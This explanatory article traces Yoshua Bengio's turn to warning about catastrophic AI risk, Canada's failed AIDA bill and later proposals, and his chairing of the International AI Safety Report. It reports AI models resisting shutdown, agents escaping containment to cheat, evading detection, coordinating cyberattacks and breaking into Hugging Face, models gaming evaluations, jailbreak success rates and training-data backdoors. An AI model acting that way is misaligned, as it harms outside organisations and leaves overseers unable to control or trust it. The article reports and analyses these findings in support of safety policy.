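# Yoshua Bengio's role in Canadian and global AI safety policy

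## Why Bengio began warning of catastrophic risk in 2023

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. He helped create deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks on data, which underlies today's chatbots and AI agents. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for this work. CBS News, in *“We're racing towards huge dangers,” AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), calls him the most cited scientist alive. In 2023 he began to warn that AI could lead to catastrophe. Since then he has pressed Canada for an AI law, chaired the International AI Safety Report, become co-chair of a United Nations scientific panel on AI and founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build a safer kind of AI.

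According to the biography in his US Senate testimony, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio received his doctorate from McGill University in 1991, joined the Université de Montréal in 1993 and later founded Mila, now one of Canada's three federally funded AI institutes. He had already worked on AI ethics before 2023. He had helped conceive the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, a statement of principles from 2017–2018, and he co-chaired the Canadian government's advisory council on AI. In those years he worried mostly about discrimination, autonomous weapons and the concentration of power, and little about humans losing control of AI.

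### What ChatGPT changed

In August 2023, Bengio described his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, about keeping control of superhuman machines, and had followed the reasoning, but it did not change his work. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. The systems in his own laboratory were far less capable than a person, and designing safety measures for machines that nobody could yet picture seemed pointless.

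When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes, and he found some. Within a month or two, he was more struck by how much it got right. It had more or less mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and reasoned noticeably better, though OpenAI had probably changed little beyond computing power and data. Bengio had also spent two years on a training method that might add the slow, deliberate reasoning these systems still lacked. He reasoned that scale had closed much of the gap with human intelligence and that laboratories like his had possible ways to close the rest, so he shortened his estimate of the time until human-level AI to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

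That number deserves some care because it is an expert's rough estimate with a stated uncertainty. In June, Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* had given 95% confidence to the same range, but for superhuman rather than human-level intelligence. His later estimates have stayed within that range. In March 2026, he told Canadian MPs that benchmark trends pointed to human-level intelligence in about five years, according to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026).

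Emotion as well as forecasting contributed to the change. TIME described a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT in a 2023 profile, and in a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said he had not taken the safety arguments seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild. A sceptic could see this as a source of bias. In the August essay, he admits that bias may affect his thinking, but adds that researchers like to think well of their work, which makes reassuring arguments emotionally appealing too.

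On 29 March 2023, Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, and his name heads its list of prominent signatories. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio wrote that he would probably not have signed a year earlier, that he had only slim hope that companies would comply, and that it was technically wrong to suppose GPT-4 would become autonomous. At that point he most feared malicious or careless people with powerful tools. He also distanced himself from "long-termism", which gives great moral weight to the far future. Patriquin (2026) recounts in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that the companies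 did not stop.

Bengio went further in May 2023, when he and Hinton were the lead signatories, according to the newsletter Obsolete, of a one-sentence statement urging the world to take the danger of human extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. That year he put the probability of a catastrophic result at twenty percent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

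On 25 July he told a US Senate subcommittee that major harm from AI depends on four factors: who has access to a powerful system, how far its goals diverge from what people intend, how much intellectual power it has, and how much scope it has to act in the world. He said governments could act on each of them. The measures he proposed included licences for access, independent audits, registration of large training runs and limits on what a capable system may do online. He cited Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as a law that regulators could adapt quickly, and called for a treaty supported by a UN agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

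### The argument, step by step

Bengio published the fullest early version of his argument about catastrophic risk in May 2023, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He structured it almost like a proof, with definitions, hypotheses and claims. It concerns what the field now calls frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

Bengio reasons that brains are biological machines, so other machines can in principle match them. A computer that learned as well as a person would then do better, because it could copy itself, pool what its copies learned and read most of the internet. He notes elsewhere that speech carries about 39 bits a second, while computers can exchange trillions of model parameters. Few scientists dispute the biology, and developers already spread training across many machines. The step from intelligence to power is weaker, since being better than people at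 mathematics does not put a system in control of a power station. In his Senate testimony, Bengio responded by asking whether it would be impossible for an AI with superhuman programming skills, internet access and a bank account to copy itself elsewhere, earn money by fraud or pay people to act for it. He claims that nobody can rule these things out, which is enough to justify precaution but falls well short of showing that they would happen.

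Misalignment means that an AI system acts on goals that differ from what its developers or users intend. Bengio compares the problem to writing a contract. Society wants corporations to supply useful things without doing harm, but the rule it can write down is closer to "maximize profit while respecting laws", and some firms pollute and pay the fine because that is cheaper than not polluting. No one drafting a contract can list every case in advance, and a more intelligent party finds more loopholes.

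Bengio told the MPs that training makes this worse. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate what people write, and people lie and do not want to die. In the second phase, it learns through rewards to strategize and achieve goals. Staying switched on and gaining control over its surroundings would help it achieve almost any goal. Researchers call such intermediate goals instrumental goals, and deception can be one of them.

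Experiments only partly support this link. In one set of tests, some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, despite an explicit instruction to leave it alone. A writer at the newsletter Human Progress replies that the same models comply when the wording or framing changes, which looks more like role-play than a stable drive to survive. This is a serious objection when predicting how models will behave, since a real drive should appear across settings. It is less reassuring about harm, because a model that role-plays self-preservation can do the same damage if it has access to real servers, and imitation was already half of Bengio's explanation.

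Competition pushes AI companies to hurry. In April 2023, Bengio wrote that the less cautious companies had the advantage after ChatGPT's release. Three years later he told MPs that companies in a race they see as winner-take-all "cut corners on safety, ethics and the public good". The race also favours agentic AI, which pursues goals through its own actions with little human oversight, because a system that needs no supervisor can take over more jobs. The failure of the pause letter is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with companies thinking the letter was wrong. There is also some evidence against the explanation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun work on a joint standards body, according to an AFP interview with Bengio published by BNN Bloomberg as *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026).

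Bengio's argument then separates two risks, misuse and loss of control. Misuse requires only a capable system and a person with terrible aims. His bleakest case is a "genocidal" individual who asks an AI for ways to destroy humanity. A nuclear bomb takes huge capital and expertise, but software is easy to copy, and users had used prompts to bypass ChatGPT's restrictions within months of its release. Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, requires no harmful intent. The two risks need different remedies because a perfectly obedient AI would eliminate loss of control but would not reduce the risk of misuse.

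In the FAQ Bengio turned the fork into arithmetic. Let *a* be the probability that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI, *b* the probability that someone would then deliberately give it a catastrophic goal, *c* the probability that someone would make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and *d* the probability that existing defences would protect us anyway. The risk, if society changes nothing, is then roughly:

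*a* × (1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)) × (1 − *d*)

Bengio asked readers to supply their own numbers. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are each one half and *d* is 0.7: the risk is about 11%. Raise *d* to 0.95 and it falls below 2%. So a great deal hangs on defence, which is perhaps the term that anyone knows least about. (The formula also treats the deliberate act and the accident as independent. If they tend to occur in the same worlds, it overstates the risk somewhat.)

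### Objections and replies

A common reply to warnings about AI is that good AIs will outnumber bad ones and defend against them. Bengio agrees that safe systems would help, but in his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he doubts that greater numbers would be enough, since the attacker chooses the weapon. A pathogen, for example, can spread unnoticed while the defenders look for a cure. Armies avoid such weapons partly because they can infect their own side, but that risk would not deter a machine. He also fears a sudden jump in ability that leaves one system far ahead of all the others. This is much less of a concern if progress stays gradual and many laboratories keep level, but nobody has shown which course AI will take.

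LeCun, his fellow laureate, rejects the conclusion. He believes the probability of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The two do not seem to have disagreed about when human-level AI might arrive. Bengio told the Senate in 2023 that LeCun, too, now thought it plausible within a few years to a couple of decades, and that both of them believed reasoning was still missing. LeCun has argued publicly that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so engineers can leave it out. Bengio answers that objection in the FAQ without naming anyone. He writes that self-preservation may emerge as an instrumental goal even if no engineer builds it in, and that someone may build it in on purpose. He agrees that an AI with no goals of its own could be a safe tool, but denies that anyone yet knows how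 to build one reliably or how to make everyone else build AI that way.

The underlying dispute is over who bears the burden of proof. Bengio holds that with stakes this high, people who say there is nothing to worry about need very strong evidence. Critics compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss justifies precaution however improbable it is. Bengio replies in the 2024 essay that the probability is not tiny, citing a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%.

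Bengio cited survey evidence again in March 2026, when he told MPs that in "a recent poll" 40% of AI researchers had put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. He did not name the poll. The most likely match is the same 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). If so, his figure was roughly accurate, but the answers were more than two years old when he called the poll recent. In that survey, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, and between 41.2% and 51.4%, depending on the wording, gave more than a 10% chance to human extinction or severe disempowerment. Bengio also told the committee that the catastrophe was either disastrous abuse of AI or rogue superintelligence, whereas most of the survey questions did not specify a cause. One version specified human inability to control the systems.

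The median answer to one version of the question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, as restated in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so a worried minority pulls the mean up. Bengio's estimate of 20% is above both. These estimates are opinions about something that has never happened, from people with no record of forecasting it. The 2025 survey found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Their unfamiliarity may explain their lower concern, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about safety.

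Some people have asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. In 2023 he answered that people don't ignore future sea-level rise just because climate change is already causing droughts, and that both camps need the same audits, oversight and regulation. He added that the publicity about extinction had sped up political work on AI in general, though this leaves open which harms governments then attend to. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* quotes the journalist Alex Reisner, who complained that a Bengio talk about future deception and political manipulation skipped the fake videos already in circulation and barely mentioned the mental-health crisis around chatbots. This may be a fair criticism of that talk, but Bengio has discussed current harms elsewhere, including biased loan algorithms with the Senate in 2023 and deepfakes,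 scams and "AI psychosis" with MPs in 2026.

### From reasoning to incidents

In 2023 the case for loss of control rested almost entirely on reasoning. Bengio wrote in the May essay that AI systems dangerous enough to escape human control did not yet exist. Laboratory evidence then began to accumulate. According to Fortune (2025), he cited deception, cheating, hacking and self-preservation in frontier models as his reason for launching LawZero in June 2025. But he pointed out in a TIME essay, *How to Make AI Safe*, that the examples so far came from controlled settings and had no major consequences.

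That reservation no longer applied after July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. On 11 September, Bengio published *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, in which he tried to explain this and other incidents from the preceding months. Agents had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated on cyberattacks that nobody had specified.

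Bengio's explanation extends the one from 2023. Developers now use trial-and-error training to make models reason through problems with checkable answers, act in the world with software tools, and behave as human raters would like. Training on human ratings encourages flattery, because raters often score a pleasing answer above a true one. After training ends, the system keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming. When several agents have overlapping goals, communicating and coordinating helps them all, so a reward-seeking agent has reason to do both. Bengio says that "seek" and "try" are shorthand for a mechanism, and that none of this requires consciousness. He forecasts that misbehaviour could grow more severe unless developers change how they train models, because a larger model trained for longer is better at finding ways to reach its goals, including loopholes.

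Bengio offers all this as hypotheses, and the incidents support some better than others. An agent that breaks out of a test environment to cheat looks very much like a reward-seeker, but it is much weaker evidence of a survival goal. The evidence for that goal still comes mainly from staged experiments. The Hugging Face breach did establish that agents can take harmful, unauthorized action against an outside organization, a possibility that critics in 2023 could still call science fiction.

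Four days after the essay, Bengio told AFP that "people like me have been expecting this for a long time". He described agents that could breach any company's cybersecurity, and others that could bond with people and persuade them to act against the common good. He called the destruction of humanity "one extreme" and said that the shutdown of a banking system would already be very serious. He wanted guardrails comparable to nuclear arms controls.

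## The push for a Canadian AI law, 2023 to 2026

When Bengio began his warnings, Canada already had an AI bill he could support. The government had introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also proposed rewriting privacy law for businesses. This was five months before ChatGPT was released, and the bill was better suited to systems that make decisions about people, for example in hiring or lending, than to general-purpose chatbots.

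### How AIDA would have worked

AIDA would have put most of its duties on companies that designed, supplied or ran a "high-impact system". A company would first have had to determine whether its system was high-impact. If it was, the company would have had to identify how the system could cause harm or produce biased results, reduce those risks, check that its measures worked, keep records, publish a plain-language description and tell the minister about serious harm. The minister could have ordered an audit, or told a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

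The original bill left the definition of a high-impact system, and much of the detail about how to comply, to regulations the government would write later. In late 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that would put a list of high-impact classes in the law and add duties for general-purpose systems. An AI and data commissioner would have overseen companies from inside the industry department, which is also responsible for helping them grow.

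While Parliament studied the bill, the federal government relied on a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI, published in September 2023. Bengio signed it but did not consider it a substitute for law. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 108* (2024), he called it useful for starting quickly but "very vague", and said nothing guaranteed companies would follow it. He also thought relying on goodwill penalized careful firms, because safety work costs money and without compulsory rules they are "forced to do as bad as the worst guy in the class". Brian Masse, a New Democrat MP, had seen a similar problem with a voluntary agreement on car repairs, which Tesla had refused to join until recently.

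### What Bengio asked for in February 2024

Bengio spoke to the committee by video on 5 February 2024. He was then co-chairing the government's advisory council on AI, which had discussed the bill. He supported AIDA "broadly" but wanted several changes.

Above all, Bengio wanted Parliament to act quickly. He said that superhuman AI could arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years. He argued that an imperfect law that regulators could adapt was better than no law or a long delay. Passing AIDA would not have protected anyone immediately, because the government planned to consult before writing the regulations, and Bengio expected enforcement to be about two years away. He therefore asked for some provisions to apply as soon as the law passed, starting with a registry of the most capable systems.

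He also wanted the high-impact classes to include threats to national security and society. His examples were systems that criminals could easily turn to cyberattacks or weapons, systems that could deceive and manipulate people at least as well as a human can, and systems that could copy themselves despite instructions not to. He wanted developers to register a system and demonstrate its safety before they finished training it. AIDA did not seem to him to cover risks that appear so early, though thieves can steal a model, or its developer can lose control of it, before any customer has used it.

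### How the registry would have applied to one company

Bengio proposed to begin with a test based on computing power. Developers would register any system above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. (The transcript has "operations per second", but the American rule counted all the operations used in training.)

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter, one of the adjustable numbers inside a model, for every word fragment in the training text. Suppose a company plans a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion word fragments:

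6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶

That is just over the threshold, so the company would have had to register before training ended, tell the government how it was keeping the model safe and secure, and hand over its safety assessments. If Parliament had also accepted Bengio's additions to the high-impact classes, those assessments would presumably have covered cyberattacks, manipulation and self-copying. At first the government would mainly have collected information, which the regulator would then have used to set standards for permits. The company would have needed a permit to continue developing the system or to release it. Bengio thought developers should pay to demonstrate safety, since they have the billions such systems require.

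A smaller developer would have had nothing to register. A model with a tenth of the parameters and half the training text would have come to about one-seventeenth of the threshold. Rick Perkins, a Conservative MP, told the committee about a company in his riding that was training AI to tell scallops from surf clams. That company would also have been far below the threshold.

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, however. A developer could stay below the threshold and still produce a dangerous system by using better methods or by further training someone else's model. Bengio called the threshold a starting point for the regulator to adjust as the science and patterns of misuse changed. The European Union had chosen a threshold ten times lower, but he described the two approaches as more or less the same.

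It is also unclear how much a company can prove about a half-trained model, since its abilities are still changing. The company could show its security arrangements and test successive versions, but this would give considerably less assurance than people expect from a bridge builder, a comparison Bengio made to the MPs.

### Objections in committee

Perkins did not want to pass a law that everyone knew was imperfect. Parliament usually takes five to ten years to return to a subject, he said, so mistakes would last. He also objected to giving the department a "blank cheque". Unlike the Canada Health Act, which sets out five principles, AIDA set out no comparable principles and would have let officials shape AI policy for years without coming back to Parliament.

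Bengio also favoured a law based on principles and warned against filling it with details, because the regulator would have to adapt quickly. This position is hard to reconcile with Perkins's complaint, since a regulator can adapt quickly only if Parliament has given it room to decide.

Greater independence for the regulator might have helped a little. Bengio did not want to leave it under a single ministry, because AI raises questions of security and foreign affairs as well as economic growth. Two law professors on the panel, Catherine Régis and Ignacio Cofone, also favoured an independent commissioner. Brad Vis, another Conservative, asked about an office that would report to Parliament. Such an office would have met part of Perkins's objection.

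Vis questioned whether the public service could do the job at all. He pointed out that the federal government could not manage its own pay system. Bengio replied that organizations outside government, mostly in the United States, were already developing ways to test AI for danger, and that working with them would be much faster than building the expertise from nothing.

Other critics wanted to separate AIDA from the privacy provisions or start again. At the previous meeting a witness had said that separating it would help, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, and one Liberal MP recalled witnesses who wanted to "rip up the bill". When another Liberal, Ryan Turnbull, asked whether Parliament should start over, Bengio again stressed the need for speed. Cofone identified a fault that MPs could have fixed without starting over. AIDA defined harm as something that happens to an individual,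 but a person turned down by a biased hiring system can rarely prove that bias was the reason, because the pattern shows up across a group.

Bernard Généreux, also a Conservative, asked whether the bill would stop terrorists and scammers. Bengio said it would make legitimate Canadian companies protect their systems from criminals but would not prevent criminals from using systems built elsewhere. He said Canada needed treaties to do that.

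### How the bill died

On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and that Parliament was prorogued. The prorogation ended the session and killed the government's unfinished bills, including C-27, which was still in committee.

Bengio's preference for an imperfect law looks better justified in hindsight, because the alternative turned out to be no law. Canada's loss was limited, though, because by his own timetable full enforcement would have begun only around spring 2026, even if Parliament had passed AIDA in spring 2024. The registry he proposed could have started earlier, but it was not part of the bill.

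The federal government opened the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years for research on AI risks. In March 2025 it announced a Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, with Bengio as chair. Neither body can compel a company to do anything. A year later the Conservative MP Michael Guglielmin said that Canada had "no AI laws here and no safety watchdog", according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 029* (2026).

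### Bengio's requests in March 2026

Bengio returned to Parliament twice in March 2026, speaking to the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology on the 12th and to the House industry committee on the 23rd. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order from which Bengio had taken his 2024 threshold. Bengio now pointed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to SB 53, a California law on frontier AI.

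Bengio told MPs that companies should publish how they manage risk while they build and deploy AI, and show that their systems will not cause harms that scientists can anticipate. He said companies could choose their own methods, but a regulator should be able to stop them.

This sounds milder than the registry and permits of 2024, but Bengio also told senators that companies should not be allowed to deploy a system unless they could give strong scientific assurances about it. That would come close to requiring a permit. He wanted a stricter test for open-weight models because anyone can download their trained parameters and a programmer can remove the safeguards.

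Bengio's two templates give regulators different powers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents or face fines, but it does not let an official block a model. Canada would have to follow Europe to get that power. Bengio led one of the working groups that drafted the European code, so he knows it well but also has a stake in its reputation. He told MPs that under the code companies simply have to do what they were already doing, except that reporting is no longer optional. This is a good argument that companies can afford to comply, but it also suggests that the code will add little safety unless regulators use their powers. Bengio told senators that he did not know how firmly regulators would use them.

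Bengio also suggested that Parliament spell out when companies are liable for harm that their AI causes. Insurers were already excluding AI from their ordinary policies, he said, so companies that wanted protection from lawsuits would need separate cover. Clear liability would then give them a financial reason to behave well.

More than a year after CAISI opened, the chair of the Senate committee asked Bengio whether the government had enough people to enforce such rules. He said no and called it a chicken-and-egg problem, because some young researchers want to work on safety, but without demand for that work they join the big American companies. In Europe, he said, the AI Act had already drawn new firms into risk evaluation.

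### Acting with other middle powers

In 2024 Bengio wanted Canada to align its rules with those of the United States. By 2026 he wanted it to act with other "middle powers" and not wait for Washington or Beijing. He named nearly all of Europe, including the United Kingdom, along with Japan, Korea, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand. Brazil and eventually India might join. He had spent much of the previous six months visiting many of these countries and talking to people in their governments.

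Part of the reason is bargaining power. If Canada alone passed a strict law, American companies could withhold their products, and scammers abroad could still use the same tools against Canadians. Ten or so countries with similar rules would be harder to ignore. Bengio would start with a few democracies because an agreement among more than 190 countries would take too long.

He also wants these countries to develop frontier AI together and promise in law not to use it against one another. He compared reliance on American and Chinese models to running an economy on oil from only two countries. If half of Canada's economy came to depend on AI, a foreign government could threaten to cut off the supply. Profits from automation might also flow abroad and leave Canada without the tax revenue to help people who lost their jobs. Canada would contribute its researchers to a partnership. Bengio saw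 very little chance that the country could lead in making chips.

The bargaining argument is most convincing for rules that are easy to follow, such as publishing a risk plan. The more burdensome a rule is, the more tempted a company will be to leave. No group of countries can easily recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. Joint development would be harder still, because the partners would have to agree on who pays and who controls the result. Bengio granted that international coordination "sounds idealistic".

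The Canadian government has since moved somewhat in this direction. In September 2026 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety. He had met his foreign counterparts after Prime Minister Mark Carney spoke to other leaders (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026). Canada also joined 19 other countries in a call for stronger oversight, though the joint statement does not bind any company (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Bengio thought governments might be approaching a turning point on regulation (The News International, *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift*, 2026).

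### Michael Geist's case against hurrying

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, testified beside Bengio at the House hearing and gave MPs very different advice. He thought AIDA had always been a rushed response to pressure to act. In his view, it largely copied the European approach, which even France had slowly backed away from, and reviving it could make Canada less competitive. Geist (2026) wrote in *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities* that Bengio "unsurprisingly" got most of the questions.

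Geist would start with a modern privacy law, followed by an AI transparency act. The act would require companies to publish their policies, disclose which works they had used to train language models, and report government and police efforts to target users or remove content. He cited the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and said a minister should not have to meet OpenAI's executives to learn when the company bans users or reports them to the police. Bengio had cited the same case to senators as an example of weak oversight.

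Bengio disputed the point about competitiveness. He blamed Europe's and Canada's slow progress on a lack of confidence and on cautious investors, and said that all but one of the American companies had accepted the European code. The exception was Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The signatures are fairly weak evidence that regulation is harmless, because companies can sign a code that mostly describes existing practice without changing much. But Geist did not show that the European rules had slowed anyone down either.

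Bengio and Geist agree that companies should disclose more. They disagree mainly about which mistake would be worse. Geist's greatest fear was that Canada would waste its opportunity "on the wrong legislation", whereas Bengio fears delay, partly because he thinks human-level AI may be about five years away. Someone who expects slower progress has much more reason to take Geist's advice.

The third witness, Colin Bennett, a political scientist at the University of Victoria, wanted an overarching AI law and thought Europe's framework was about right. He also said Canadian policy had suffered from a lack of genuine public consultation. When he proposed citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would deliberate on AI, Bengio gave a thumbs-up on the video link.

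### Bill C-34 and the law today

The government's next bill was narrower. On 10 June 2026 it announced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which covers social media and AI chatbots. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce it (Government of Canada, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). The bill would temporarily bar children under 16 from having social media accounts. Chatbot services would have to intervene when a user is in crisis and could not let a chatbot pose as a human (DLA Piper, *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*, 2026).

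Geist had argued against this kind of law in March. An earlier online harms bill had exempted private messages and had not required companies to monitor what users wrote. He thought extending such rules to chatbots would mean "gutting" those protections.

Bengio had told senators in March that a full ban on AI for children was possible but had drawbacks. He preferred guardrails built into the chatbot for conversations with vulnerable people and tested by the chatbot's developer. C-34's crisis duty is a step in that direction. But the chatbot rules apply to services that people talk to, while the registry he proposed in 2024 would have applied to the training of the most powerful models, even if the public never used them.

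Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada called the bill a good first step but said much depends on the details, according to rdnewsnow's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026). Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wanted Ottawa to do more about chatbots that flatter their users. Bengio had told senators that this eagerness to please was probably the most problematic thing about chatbots.

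The dispute over how much to leave to future regulations has also returned. Geist (2026) writes in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the bill leaves dozens of key issues to them. One MP defended this by claiming that settling them all would require a 1,500-page bill. The House heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. On 5 December the bill was still in committee and ready to be amended, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

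Canada still has no federal law written for frontier AI, and the 2023 code is voluntary. Older laws do apply. By March 2026, the federal Privacy Commissioner was investigating ChatGPT over the use of Canadians' personal data to train it, and xAI's chatbot Grok over sexualized images.

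## Chairing the International AI Safety Report and advising the UN, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, while Parliament was still studying AIDA, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union that frontier AI could cause serious harm. Britain also announced a "State of the Science" report, which became the International AI Safety Report, and asked Bengio to chair it. His team has since published an interim version, two full editions and two short updates.

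### Who writes the report and who has the last word

About 30 people write the report. Two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, coordinated the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior academic advisers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel nominated by governments and international organizations. The figure of more than 100 experts, often used in publicity for the report, includes many of these advisers and nominees.

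For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated a panel member. These nominees may give only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to do with it. A government can object to a sentence in the AI report but cannot remove it. At the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, governments by contrast approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The drawback of the AI report's process is that no government has formally agreed to the findings, so each can ignore them more easily.

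Bengio oversees the report throughout and has ultimate responsibility for it, although he and the writers share full discretion over its content. The British government commissioned the report, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The UK AI Security Institute provides much of the support staff, and Mila, the institute Bengio founded, provides the rest.

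The report makes no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. How much risk to accept in the meantime is a political choice. Leaving that choice out of the report also has a practical advantage, since nominees from China, France and Saudi Arabia are much more likely to agree on what an experiment found than on who should regulate AI.

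Bengio makes his own proposals outside the report, in speeches, essays and testimony, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the chair's views. OpenAI announced striking test results for its o3 model in December 2024, after the writers had finished the first full edition, and Bengio discussed them in a separate chair's note. His tone can differ greatly from the report's. According to the February 2026 edition, current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. In September, Bengio told AFP "we're losing control" (*'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, Digital Journal, 2026). The summer's incidents explain part of that gap, but the report also defines loss of control strictly, as a situation in which nobody has a clear way to regain it.

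### From the interim report to the key updates

The interim report came out in May 2024, before a second summit in Seoul, with contributions from 75 experts. They projected that by the end of 2026 developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times as much computing power as the largest models of 2023, using methods 3 to 20 times as efficient. Multiplying the two ranges gives an effective increase in computing power of 120 to 2,000 times.

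The interim report was fairly reassuring on biological weapons. The few available studies gave no clear evidence that AI helped an attacker obtain a pathogen more easily than the internet did.

That assessment had changed by the first full report, in January 2025. The report cited a test in which experts preferred biological-threat plans from OpenAI's o1 model to plans by people with relevant doctorates 72% of the time. The earlier comparison had been only with a search engine. An attacker with a better plan would still need materials and laboratory skill, and the report made no claim about how much o1 would help a real attacker. It also sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from wide use of AI across society, and the 2026 edition kept those categories.

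Bengio's team then decided that a yearly report was too slow. In October 2025 it published its first "key update", which covered AI capabilities. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The update attributed much of the recent progress to techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as letting the model work through more intermediate steps before answering. Companies had also begun to release models with extra safeguards against biological misuse.

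A second update followed in November, on whether safeguards work. Its writers reported that skilled attackers could get past the defences of leading models about half the time if they had ten attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, then:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5

A defence that stops about 93% of individual attempts still fails about half the time against someone who tries ten times. The update also covered research in which about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. More encouragingly, the number of companies with a published safety framework had more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12.

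### The 2026 edition

The second full report appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In one competition, an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. At least 700 million people used leading AI systems weekly, though in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably fewer than 10% of people used AI.

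The evidence on biological weapons now included decisions by AI developers. Several had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such weapons. These decisions are evidence of uncertainty more than of danger, but they show that the companies took the risk seriously enough to spend money on it.

The most awkward finding was that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Much of the evidence on these risks, including a good part of the report's own, comes from such tests.

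This edition of the International AI Safety Report draws on evidence published before December 2025. It therefore does not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and its estimate of what AI agents could do was out of date within months.

### How the report treats disagreement

The 2025 edition described three positions on loss of control. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. There was little dispute that existing systems could not yet cause it, and the edition said so. The 2026 edition repeated that judgement but added that systems were improving in relevant abilities, such as working without supervision.

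Bengio and colleagues treat jobs similarly. They write that some economists expect new jobs to make up for the ones AI removes, while others think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. They found no effect on overall employment so far, but they did find signs of lower demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Either group of economists could accept both findings, since an early drop in demand for junior writers might spread or fade.

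This approach lets people who disagree sign the same document, but a minister learns little from it about how to weigh the positions. "Experts disagree" could mean an even split or one dissenter in twenty. The 2026 edition partly fixes this by adding forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, and four OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to faster progress. Readers still have to decide how likely each scenario is.

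### Criticism of the report

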